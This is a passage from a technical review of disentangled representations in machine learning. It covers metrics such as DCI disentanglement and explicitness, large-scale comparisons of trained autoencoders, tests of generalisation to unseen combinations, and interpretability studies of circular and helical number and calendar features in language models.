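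Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Nothing marks the random tokens, so the network's estimates of the five processes become correlated, and a factored code can't store these correlations. At every replacement rate they tried, from 0.1% to 50%, the network compressed its code to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The code stayed close to the factored one at rates of 5% or lower. At higher rates, it later expanded into more dimensions and the network's predictions improved.

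They interpret the early compression as a built-in preference for factored codes. It could also occur because the state of each process on its own is the most useful thing to learn first, and correlations add smaller improvements later. The larger transformer is stronger evidence for a preference because it had enough room for the joint code throughout training and still did not use it, although the joint code would not have improved its predictions. All the worlds in this study consisted of a few cleanly separated processes, so testing whether the same structure appears in models trained with real text and images requires measurements on those models.

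## Comparisons of many trained models on later tasks

Experiments in small worlds, such as the Flatland test of four codes, usually compare only a few codes, so one unusual training run can decide the result. Researchers have therefore also trained hundreds or thousands of encoders, varying the training method, its settings and the random seed. They score each encoder for disentanglement on artificial images with known factors, then freeze it and train decoders on its codes to solve a later task. If disentanglement helps, codes with higher scores should lead to better results. Researchers usually test this with the rank correlation between scores and results, which is 1 if the two orderings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

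### What the scores measure

The usual scores don't test whether changes in the world act on the code as matrices. Most of them ask whether each factor has coordinates of its own. To compute DCI disentanglement, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, one trains a decoder to predict the K factors and records how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction. If p_j is the share of a coordinate's importance that goes to factor j, the coordinate's score is

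D = 1 + Σ_j p_j · log_K p_j.

A coordinate scores 1 if it matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The score for the whole code is the average of these scores, weighted by each coordinate's importance. The mutual information gap is higher when the coordinate that carries the most information about a factor carries much more than the next one. For the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, researchers hold one factor fixed, vary the others and test whether a simple classifier can identify the fixed factor from the codes.

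Some of these scores penalise codes that a linear decoder can read perfectly. In the grid-world code, the cosine and sine of the column are equally informative about it, so the mutual information gap is zero even though the code is a linear disentangled representation. If a code stores two factors along perpendicular axes at 45° to the coordinate axes, both coordinates matter equally for both factors and DCI disentanglement is 0. So a weak correlation between such scores and later success is weak evidence about linear form. A strong correlation is also ambiguous, because a score that depends on predicting the factors may partly measure how much information the code holds.

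### Reading factors from few examples

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models by combining six variants of the variational autoencoder with six settings, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. All the models learned from still images without labels, and each code had ten coordinates.

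They also proved that such training cannot guarantee disentanglement without further assumptions about the models and the data. For example, suppose that two independent factors each follow a standard bell-shaped distribution. Rotating the plane of their values by 45° gives two new numbers that have the same joint distribution but each depend on both factors. No one can tell from the images alone which pair of numbers generated them. A linear decoder could undo this rotation, but it could not undo one that turns each point by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, which also preserves the distribution.

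In the experiments, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed.

The later task was to predict the factors from the code with logistic regression or boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Most disentanglement scores correlated with accuracy on the variants of dSprites, but the correlation was weaker or absent on some other datasets. To measure how well decoders learned from few examples, Locatello and colleagues divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. More disentangled models did not reliably have higher ratios.

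That ratio can favour a worse code. A code whose accuracy rises from 45% to 90% has a ratio of 0.5, while one that rises from 30% to 50% has a ratio of 0.6, despite being less accurate at both sizes. Locatello and colleagues also caution that their models did not reliably become disentangled, so models trained with labels might give different results. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), concludes only that disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples a later task needs.

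### Solving visual puzzles

*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used a harder task. Its puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. In every row, the pictures share the values of one, two or three factors, such as wall colour and object shape. The solver must work out which factors these are and choose the missing picture from six candidates.

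A linear decoder cannot solve these puzzles from any code. Its score for a candidate would be the sum of a term for the eight given pictures and a term for the candidate. The first term is the same for all six candidates, so it cannot affect the choice. Van Steenkiste and colleagues used a non-linear network that compares the pictures in pairs, adds up the results and passes the sum through another network. They trained 3,600 of these networks on the codes of 360 encoders.

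During the first 20,000 training steps (640,000 puzzles), the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy, but by 100,000 steps (3.2 million puzzles) they no longer did. Reconstruction error, which indicates how much of the image the code has lost, then predicted accuracy better. This was mainly because of the worse half of the models, some of which may have lost information the puzzles required. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with encoders trained on pairs of related images, and again found a benefit only when the reasoning network had seen few puzzles.

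### Plotting a decoder's loss against its capacity

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) used a measure called explicitness to assess how easily a decoder can read a code, separately from how well the code's coordinates match the factors. Neither of the studies above made this distinction. Ridgeway and Mozer had used "explicitness" for the success of a linear decoder alone, but the newer measure also accounts for how much a more powerful decoder would improve on the linear one.

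To compute it, train a series of decoders of increasing capacity to predict a factor and plot each decoder's loss on new data against its capacity. In the version with neural networks, the first decoder is linear. The others have two hidden layers of increasing width, and their capacity depends on how many more weights they have than the linear decoder. Let κ₁, …, κ_T be the capacities and ℓ₁, …, ℓ_T the losses. The area between the curve and the code's own lowest loss, ℓ_min, is

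A = Σ [(ℓ_(t−1) + ℓ_t)/2 − ℓ_min] · (κ_t − κ_(t−1)),

where the sum runs from t = 2 to the capacity at which the loss reaches ℓ_min. Explicitness is

E = 1 − A / [½ · (κ_T − κ₁) · (ℓ_base − ℓ_best)].

Here ℓ_base is the loss of a decoder that ignores the code, and ℓ_best is the lowest loss possible for any code, usually 0. The denominator is the area of the triangle under a straight line from ℓ_base at the lowest capacity to ℓ_best at the highest. E is 0 if the loss falls along that line, and 1 if a linear decoder already achieves the code's lowest loss.

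With capacities 0 to 4, a baseline loss of 1 and a best loss of 0, the denominator is 2. Some made-up curves then give:

| Code | Losses at capacities 0 to 4 | Area A | Explicitness E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear decoder reads it perfectly | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy, but more capacity doesn't help | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Some non-linearity helps | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
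| Only the largest decoder can read it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3.5 | −0.75 |

A code that maps every image to the same vector has an explicitness of 1, because more decoder capacity never lowers the loss, so explicitness does not measure how much information a code holds. Eastwood and colleagues therefore report explicitness alongside informativeness, which is 1 minus the lowest loss. If both equal 1 and the first decoder is linear, the code determines the factors up to an invertible linear change of coordinates.

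They compared codes for about a million photographs of a robot arm, which vary in seven factors. They used neural networks and random forests as decoders, and measured a forest's capacity by the maximum depth of its trees.

| Code | DCI disentanglement, networks | Explicitness, networks | Explicitness, forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors plus noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| True factors, linearly mixed | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
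| Variational autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE, with a stronger penalty | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Network trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Linear mixing does not change how easily a linear decoder can recover the factors, but it lowers DCI disentanglement almost to its minimum. It also makes the code harder for random forests to decode, because the coordinates no longer line up with the factors. With neural networks as decoders, the β-VAE has three times the DCI disentanglement of the ordinary autoencoder but only slightly higher explicitness. Giving each factor its own coordinate therefore helps a linear decoder very little.

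The score for raw pixels shows a weakness of the measure. The capacity scale starts at the same point for a linear decoder of thousands of pixels as for one of a ten-coordinate code, although the first has far more weights. Among ordinary autoencoders, explicitness rose from 0.72 with ten coordinates to 0.93 with 500. Switching from a logarithmic to a linear capacity scale also affected the results, but it changed the ranking noticeably only for raw pixels with network decoders.

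Eastwood and colleagues then tested whether explicitness predicts success on 14 later tasks. Seven tasks were to predict a weighted sum of the factors, and the other seven were to classify whether a factor was above its median. They compared 30 codes from three kinds of autoencoder, using low-capacity decoders that were either linear or forests with trees at most ten levels deep.

| Later decoder | Correlation with DCI disentanglement | Correlation with informativeness | Correlation with explicitness |
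|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Shallow random forest | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The later tasks largely repeat the original measurement, which helps explain the correlation of 0.96. If linear decoders can read each factor, a suitably weighted sum of their outputs solves the first seven tasks. Half the codes had ten coordinates and half had 50, which may also have raised the correlation. Unlike the visual puzzles, none of the tasks required a decoder to compare factors.

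Eastwood and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 100 to 10,000. With more data, the gaps between the learned codes and the ideal ones shrank, and small and large codes became more alike.

### Does information matter more than arrangement?

Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, argue that disentanglement is unnecessary for visual reasoning and that a code's informativeness matters more. They reused van Steenkiste and colleagues' puzzles to test 360 variational autoencoders and 360 encoders trained with BYOL, a method that trains a network to give similar codes to altered versions of the same image and does nothing to separate the factors. For each encoder, they trained five reasoning models of the original kind and five transformers, for 7,200 in all.

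| Puzzle images | Reasoning model | Best autoencoder code | Best BYOL code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes | Original network | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| 3DShapes | Transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| dSprites | Original network | 68.7% | 72.2% |
| dSprites | Transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% |

The BYOL codes did better in all four comparisons, although they were less disentangled. On 3DShapes, a dataset of coloured objects in a room, the best BYOL codes scored about 0.13 on a measure similar to DCI disentanglement, while the best autoencoders scored 0.60 or more.

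Nai and colleagues also looked for the property that best predicts puzzle accuracy. For autoencoders with the original reasoning network on 3DShapes, the rank correlation with accuracy after 10,000 steps was 0.86 for informativeness and 0.57 for the FactorVAE score. To adjust for informativeness, they then compared each code's disentanglement with the average for the five codes closest to it in informativeness. The remaining correlations with accuracy were between 0.09 and 0.28 after 1,000 steps and between −0.10 and 0.10 after 10,000 steps.

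Long training can't explain the result from Nai and colleagues. They trained for only 10,000 steps, or 320,000 puzzles, which falls within the period when van Steenkiste and colleagues had found a benefit. The 2019 results after 3.2 million puzzles do fit the common reply that arrangement stops mattering only when the later decoder is large and has seen enough data to untangle any code.

A better explanation is how Nai and colleagues measured informativeness. Eastwood and colleagues define it as the best result any decoder can achieve, but Nai and colleagues measured how well logistic or linear regression predicts the factors, which depends on the code's format as well as its content. When they used a non-linear network instead, its accuracy was similar for all the codes and correlated less with success on the puzzles. Their results therefore suggest that a code doesn't need one coordinate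 per factor, but that an easily readable format helps, even when the later decoder is non-linear.

Their logistic regression also included a non-linear step, because it picked the factor value with the highest linear score. If the columns lie on a line, the score 2kx − k², for k from 0 to 7, is highest when k equals the column x, so this classifier can identify column 3, which no single threshold can. Van Steenkiste and colleagues had trained a separate classifier for each value against all the others. This difference may explain why Nai and colleagues measured higher accuracy on the same kinds of codes.

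They also measured how much a nuisance factor affects a decoder's predictions. A logistic regression predicts one factor, and its unfairness is the average change in the distribution of its predictions when another factor takes a particular value. A decoder that ignores the nuisance perfectly scores 0. Unfairness had a rank correlation of −0.96 with informativeness for the autoencoders and −0.97 for BYOL. With the FactorVAE score, the correlations were −0.60 and 0.28, respectively. However, when factors vary independently, a decoder that always predicts the right value has an unfairness of 0, so accurate decoders should have low unfairness whatever the format of the code. They did not project out the nuisance, so the test doesn't show whether a projection would have helped.

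### Unseen combinations of factors

In all the experiments so far, the encoders could learn from every combination of factors. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) removed some combinations from the training images and asked autoencoders to reconstruct them. They compared six variants, with three random seeds each, on dSprites and 3DShapes. In the easiest condition, they removed one small region of the space of combinations, such as small ellipses in one corner at certain angles. In a harder condition, they removed every square from the right half of the picture but kept other shapes there and squares on the left. In the hardest, they removed every shape from the right half.

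The models succeeded only in the easiest condition, and more disentangled models did no better. On the missing squares, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there. Montero and colleagues also trained an image generator that received the true factors directly, and it failed to draw the missing squares as well. In a further experiment, a model had to change one property of an image to match another image:

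| Missing from training | Disentanglement score | Error on training images | Error on missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small region of combinations | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| Part of one factor's range | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

These experiments test whether a network can generate an image from a code, which is much harder than reading a factor from it. A linear decoder that receives the true factors can identify a square on the right by giving position a weight of zero. The failures would matter for linear decoding only if the encoder also failed.

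Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) found in *Lost in Latent Space* that when models failed to draw an unseen combination, their encoders had also put it in the wrong place in the latent space, often overlapping the codes of familiar images. This happened even in models whose disentanglement scores were typically above 0.95. Moving a square to the right changed the shape part of the code, so such codes don't meet the 2018 definition. Training on some combinations had not made the encoders equivariant on the rest.

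In work based on *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representations* (2023), Tonnaer tested linear disentangled codes learned with known transformations and found that they also generalised poorly to unseen combinations. The result depended partly on the measure, because some models encoded unseen combinations fairly well but reconstructed them badly. A linear decoder needs only the encoding, so it may perform better than the poor reconstructions suggest.

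Other evidence is more favourable to disentanglement. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020) compared 1,080 models and found that disentanglement was a good predictor of performance on later tasks when the data was unlike the training data. However, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls the relationship between disentanglement and performance on new combinations an open debate, and notes that Montero and colleagues had tested only unsupervised models and models that represent each object separately. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also describes the relationship as unclear and focuses on factors that interact, where even highly disentangled models have failed.

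## Measurements in pretrained vision and language models

The developers of large image and language models do not assign each factor a subspace or supply a list of transformations. If separate subspaces appear anyway, they must come from the data, the architecture or the training task. To look for them, researchers give a trained model inputs whose factors they know and examine the vectors it produces. Shai and colleagues had found separate subspaces in transformers trained on five hidden processes, but they had designed the data to contain those separate processes.

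### Additive codes and linear actions

Most of the tests on vision models look for additive factorization, which means that each representation is a sum of one vector per factor value. In the grid world, such a code has the form

z(x, y, c) = u₁(x) + u₂(y) + u₃(c).

Every disentangled representation of the grid world has this additive form, because the parts in the column, row and colour subspaces each depend only on their own factor. But an additive code need not be disentangled. For column x and row y, the number x + 8y is additive and distinguishes all 64 positions, but it encodes both factors along one line, so no linear projection can remove the row and keep the column.

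An additive code need not have a linear action either. If the vectors for the eight columns are arbitrary points in a plane, the code can still be a sum, but in general no single matrix maps each column's vector to the next.

The difference almost disappears when every factor has only two values. If the vectors uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0) are linearly independent and the origin is at the average of all the codes, switching a factor reverses the sign of one component and leaves the others unchanged. Each factor therefore acts linearly on its own subspace.

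### What decoders need for unseen combinations

A vision model sees only a small share of the possible combinations of objects, colours and backgrounds. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what shape a code must have if linear decoders trained on some combinations are to work on all of them. They keep the encoder fixed, train one decoder per factor, and specify which training sets are allowed. They then state three requirements:

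- Divisibility: for every combination of factor values, the space contains a point to which the decoders assign that combination.
- Transferability: decoders trained on any allowed set identify every factor correctly in all combinations, seen and unseen.
- Stability: decoders trained on any two allowed sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, since a decoder cannot identify a combination correctly if no point in the space corresponds to it.

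The main theorem concerns k factors with two values each and linear decoders trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct answer. The allowed training sets can be either all those with 2^(k−1) + 1 of the 2^k combinations, just over half, or all the "crosses", each containing one central combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor. If the three requirements hold, the code is additive, and the vectors uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0) for different factors are at right angles.

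The proof relies on a known property of gradient descent. When a linear decoder can separate two classes, training turns its weights towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. This direction is parallel to the shortest segment between the classes, where each class includes all weighted averages of its points. We can scale the decoder so that the ends of this segment score +1 and −1. For crosses, with colour and shape as two of the factors, the argument is:

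1. All the combinations in a cross have the same colour except one. That one is alone in its class, so it must score exactly +1 or −1. Every combination is the exception in some cross, and stability makes the colour decoder the same for all crosses. Every combination therefore scores +1 or −1 for colour, whatever its other factors.
2. The shortest segment runs from the exception to a weighted average of the other combinations. Compare this cross with the one centred on the exception. Their segments are parallel and equally long, and applying the shape decoder to both gives λ + γ = 0, where λ and γ are the weights that the two averages give to combinations with a different shape. Weights cannot be negative, so both are zero. The segment therefore joins two combinations that differ only in colour.
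3. The same decoder gives the same segment in every cross, so a colour change always adds the same vector. Since this holds for every factor, the code is a sum.
4. A shape change leaves the colour score unchanged, so its vector is perpendicular to the colour decoder's weights. Those weights are parallel to the vector for a colour change, so the two changes are at right angles.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that an additive code with orthogonal differences meets all three requirements. The 2^k combinations form 2^(k−1) pairs that differ only in colour, so a training set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations must contain a complete pair. When the differences are orthogonal, no two points from opposite classes are closer together than the two points in such a pair. Every allowed training set therefore leads to the same colour decoder.

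### How much depends on stability

A small example separates the effect of stability from that of success on unseen combinations. Let two factors a and b each be 0 or 1, and let the code be a·u + b·v, where u = (1, 0) and v has length 1. Train a decoder for a on three combinations: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the angle between u and v is at most 90°, the closest points of the two classes are the origin and u, so the decoder's threshold is 0.5 on the first coordinate. The unseen combination (0, 1) has the code v, whose first coordinate is the cosine of that angle.

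| Angle between u and v | First coordinate of the unseen combination | Answer for a |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | Correct, with the same score as (0, 0) |
| 75° | 0.26 | Correct, but closer to the threshold |
| 45° | 0.71 | Wrong |

At 45°, some linear decoder classifies all four combinations correctly, but training on these three does not find it. At 75°, decoders trained on any three combinations classify the fourth correctly, although their probabilities differ. In this example, generalization therefore requires an angle above 60°, whereas stability requires a right angle. Additivity also depends on stability. If one corner of a square moves slightly, every decoder still classifies correctly, but the code is no longer additive.

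The word "requires" in the paper's title therefore depends on stability, a strict condition that Uselis and colleagues call an idealization and suggest relaxing in future work. Ordinary training does not literally satisfy it, because on separable data the weights keep growing and the probabilities never settle. The proof instead uses the weights' limiting direction at a fixed scale. The theorem also takes the encoder as given, so it does not predict that training will produce such an encoder.

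A separate result, which does not assume stability, is that linear decoders for k factors need a code with at least k dimensions. Each decoder for a two-valued factor divides the space with a flat boundary, and k boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most C(k, 0) + … + C(k, d) regions. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three two-valued factors. The bound does not depend on the number of values per factor, because a code can space the values along a line and a decoder can pick the value with the highest linear score. If each score can take only two levels, one for a match and one for a mismatch, n values per factor require 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, which raises the minimum for the grid world from 3 to 22.

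### Additive factorization in image encoders

Uselis and colleagues then examined more than two dozen pretrained encoders. Most were CLIP and SigLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions, and others were DINO models, which learn from images alone. The researchers used images from three datasets to examine the encoders: dSprites with added colours, photographs of a robot arm, and PUG-Animal, which contains computer-generated animals against 64 backgrounds.

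To measure additivity, they kept only the part of each vector that linear decoders for the factors use. They rescaled this part so that it varied equally in every direction, a step called whitening. The vector u for a factor value is the average over all images with that value, after subtracting the overall average. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ|z − (u₁ + … + u_k)|² / Σ|z − z̄|²,

where z̄ is the overall average and both sums run over all images. A score of 1 means that the sums reproduce every vector exactly.

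Whitening prevents one strong factor from dominating R². In a made-up example with two factors, where the code contained no information about one of them, R² was 0.991 without whitening and 0.564 with it. Even a moderate whitened score therefore does not guarantee that the code contains information about every factor.

| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
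| Average absolute cosine between directions of different factors | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |

Within a single factor, the average absolute cosine was 0.53 to 0.55 in the pretrained encoders. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84°, so the factors are close to orthogonal. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so the comparison with the untrained network is more informative. It shows that training reduces the overlap that the architecture and images produce by themselves.

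The success of linear decoders does not by itself show that representations are additive. Uselis and colleagues constructed codes from which linear decoders could read two factors perfectly, yet the codes' R² scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.83. A linear decoder only requires each vector to fall on the correct side of its boundaries, so vectors can move within those boundaries without causing errors.

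On dSprites, the factors determine every pixel, so the variance that the sums leave unexplained must come from interactions between factors, such as a colour change that affects squares differently from hearts. A projection that removes the average directions of colour would leave any interactions in other directions. Uselis and colleagues found that the unexplained variance was spread over many directions and concluded that it had no concentrated structure, but many small interactions would also produce this spread. PUG-Animal's animals and backgrounds alone allow 67 × 63 = 4,221 independent interaction patterns.

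The researchers trained decoders on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three datasets, encoders with more additive representations, as measured by R², had higher accuracy on the unseen combinations. The untrained network had low R² and low accuracy. The relationship held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where accuracy was already near its maximum.

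Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the decoders also determine which part of the vector enters R². The score rose when the decoders had more training data, even though the encoder was unchanged. However, the same pattern appeared when the decoders were CLIP's own text vectors, such as the one for "A picture of a castle", which required no further training. It also appeared on images described by an adjective and a noun, where the average absolute cosine between adjective and noun directions in one CLIP model was 0.07.

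These results are evidence for approximate additive factorization, but not for a linear action. Uselis and colleagues found that ordered factors occupy few dimensions. In one CLIP-type model, the six sizes in dSprites lay almost on a line, and orientation followed a gentle curve in a plane. But they did not test whether a single matrix maps each value to the next.

### Days and months on a circle

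Research on language models comes closer to testing a linear action. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal vectors by sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They then grouped dictionary vectors with similar directions. In some groups, the days of the week or the months formed a circle in calendar order. On an ideal circle, day α has the coordinates (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), and moving to the next day is a rotation by about 51°.

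To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 also has circles, so a circular code does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

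For the two stronger models, they changed the day or month inside the network. They fitted a linear map from the five main directions of variation to the ideal circle, moved the vector to the position of another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. They compared the model's score for the original answer with its score for the answer the new day should produce. In early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the entire vector, and usually more effect than replacing all five main directions.

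With the fitted plane in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the original answer's score was on average 2.58 below the new answer's. With the sparse autoencoder's plane, the gap was 2.01. But when the researchers used the layer-8 planes in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still produced a gap of 2.32 in favour of the new answer, while the fitted plane had no useful effect. The autoencoder may therefore have found a plane that the model uses across several layers.

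A matrix that moves each day to the next would exist even if the days had random positions, because seven points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions are almost always affinely independent. With random positions, however, the cycle would involve three planes that turn by 51°, 103° and 154° per day, with similar variation in each. It is therefore informative that the plane with the most variation shows the days in calendar order. Engels and colleagues set the position on the circle directly instead of applying one rotation to every day, so their intervention is strong evidence for the circle but indirect evidence for a linear action.

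### Reading a circle with a linear decoder

A circle is sometimes called a non-linear feature because no single direction captures it. Engels and colleagues explain in a footnote that it is still linear in another sense, since it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. A linear projection can therefore isolate or remove the whole circle.

As with the columns of the grid world, a linear decoder can identify any one day or any set of consecutive days, such as the weekend, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest using this plane alone.

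Calculating with two circles is harder. If one circle stores the day α and another the number of days β to add, the answer's first coordinate is

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β,

with α and β converted to angles. Adding a fixed number of days is a fixed rotation, which a matrix can perform. When β varies from question to question, the model needs products of coordinates, and a linear decoder can't compute these.

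### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a richer version of the same structure in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They approximate the vector for a number a from 0 to 99 by a matrix C times the list

[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This generalized helix combines a line with four circles. Adding 1 moves the number one step along the line and turns the circles by 180°, 72°, 36° and 3.6°. With a constant coordinate added, a single matrix can describe all these changes. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, so a linear decoder can read parity from it, and the circle with period 10 follows the last digit. The numbers 0 to 99 do not form a group under this step, because it does not take 99 back to 0. In GPT-J, the value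 along the main direction of variation jumps at 100, where three-digit numbers begin.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the helix approximation of the right number's vector. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. For comparison, they inserted the right number's full vector, or only its components along the nine main directions of variation, since the helix also has nine terms.

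| Task | Full vector | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix produced 86% of the effect of the full vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the number of terms alone does not explain the helix's effect. On three of the six tasks, the nine main directions did better than the helix, which suggests that the models also use other information about numbers.

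Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation. In GPT-J, attention layers copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the text, and later non-linear layers combine them into a helix for a + b. At some layers, the nine-term helix for the sum approximated the vector's effect better than its 27 main directions did. Because the rotation depends on b, combining the helices requires the kind of product in the formula for adding days.

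### Seven separate states

Early Monday morning might lie between Sunday and Monday on the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues found small shifts of this kind and took them as evidence of a continuous code for time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this interpretation in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days of the week.

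Variation in clock time was almost perpendicular to the weekday plane. Its main direction was at 88° to the plane, and 99.8% of the variation between the averages for different hours lay outside it. Within the plane, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size to those from clock times.

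Moving the vector halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the time direction outside the plane changed the predicted hour by 1.1 hours one way and 1.8 hours the other. Day and hour therefore have largely separate directions, as a disentangled code requires.

Points on the circle between the days also seem to have no meaning of their own. When the researchers moved a vector steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. When a sentence expressed doubt between two days, the vector usually moved from one of the days towards the centre, not around the circle towards the other. These results are evidence against a continuous rotation, but they are compatible with a linear action of the seven-day cycle, which needs only seven states.

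Gupta and colleagues also examined how the surrounding text affects the weekday vectors. They collected passages that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six. Within the weekday plane, vectors for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. After they subtracted the average of the seven versions of each passage, the scatter fell to 0.23. A shift shared by all seven days therefore accounted for about seven-eighths of the variance within each day.

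Context and weekday therefore combine almost additively in this plane, but the plane is not a separate weekday subspace, because context moves vectors within it. The shifts are large compared with the distance between neighbouring days (0.90 of the radius), so a decoder that used only these two coordinates would often confuse days across contexts. It would need information about context from other coordinates to cancel the shifts.

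A model can also contain a circular representation without using it to calculate. Feucht and colleagues (2026), cited by Gupta and colleagues, report that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Other networks may not use linear subspaces at all. Csordás and colleagues (2024), cited by Engels and colleagues, found that recurrent networks can store sequences in non-linear codes.

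### Symmetry in the text

The circles may come from patterns in how people write. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. They prove that this regularity produces circles in simple word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Similar reasoning explains why historical years form a smooth curve and why linear decoders can read the latitude and longitude of cities.

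Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the result to other groups. For words x and y, let Pₓ and P_y be their frequencies and Pₓy the frequency with which they appear together. Define

M(x, y) = (Pₓy − PₓP_y) / [½(Pₓy + PₓP_y)],

which is positive if the words appear together more often than chance predicts. According to earlier work, the main coordinates of a trained word embedding are approximately the leading eigenvectors of M, after centring, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

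Suppose each entry of M depends only on the interval between two months. Shifting every month by one then leaves M unchanged, so the shift maps each eigenvector to an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The shift therefore acts as a matrix on the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors for each eigenvalue, although nobody designed this linear action. For twelve months, these subspaces split into irreducible parts, most of which are planes that the shift rotates by a multiple of 30°.

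In 17 million words of Wikipedia text, the interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in M across pairs of months. From one month to the next, the angle advanced by a median of 31° in one plane and 66° in another, close to the predicted 30° and 60°. The theory also worked for a group in which the order of operations matters, the transpositions and inversions of the 24 major and minor chords. In Bach's chorales, this symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in M, and the predicted and measured positions of the chords in the main plane had an average cosine of 0.98.

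Storan and colleagues analysed vectors for 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters. If the similarity between two objects' vectors depends only on their angular distance in the sky, rotations of the sky should act on blocks of three, five and seven dimensions. The model's main directions roughly followed this order. Its best three-dimensional match to the true sky positions had an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the researchers shuffled the objects. But angular distance explained only 49% of the variation in similarity. The theorems apply to word embeddings, and their extension to language models relies on measurements like these.

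Symmetry in the statistics does not guarantee a split into factors. Suppose words vary in two cyclic factors, and their statistics depend only on the interval between words in each factor. If M is a sum of one term per factor, its non-constant eigenvectors can be chosen so that each depends on a single factor, and the embedding is disentangled. If M is a product of two such terms, it can also have eigenvectors that depend on both factors, like the x + c pair in the mixed grid-world code. An embedding that uses these eigenvectors may have no separate subspace for each factor.

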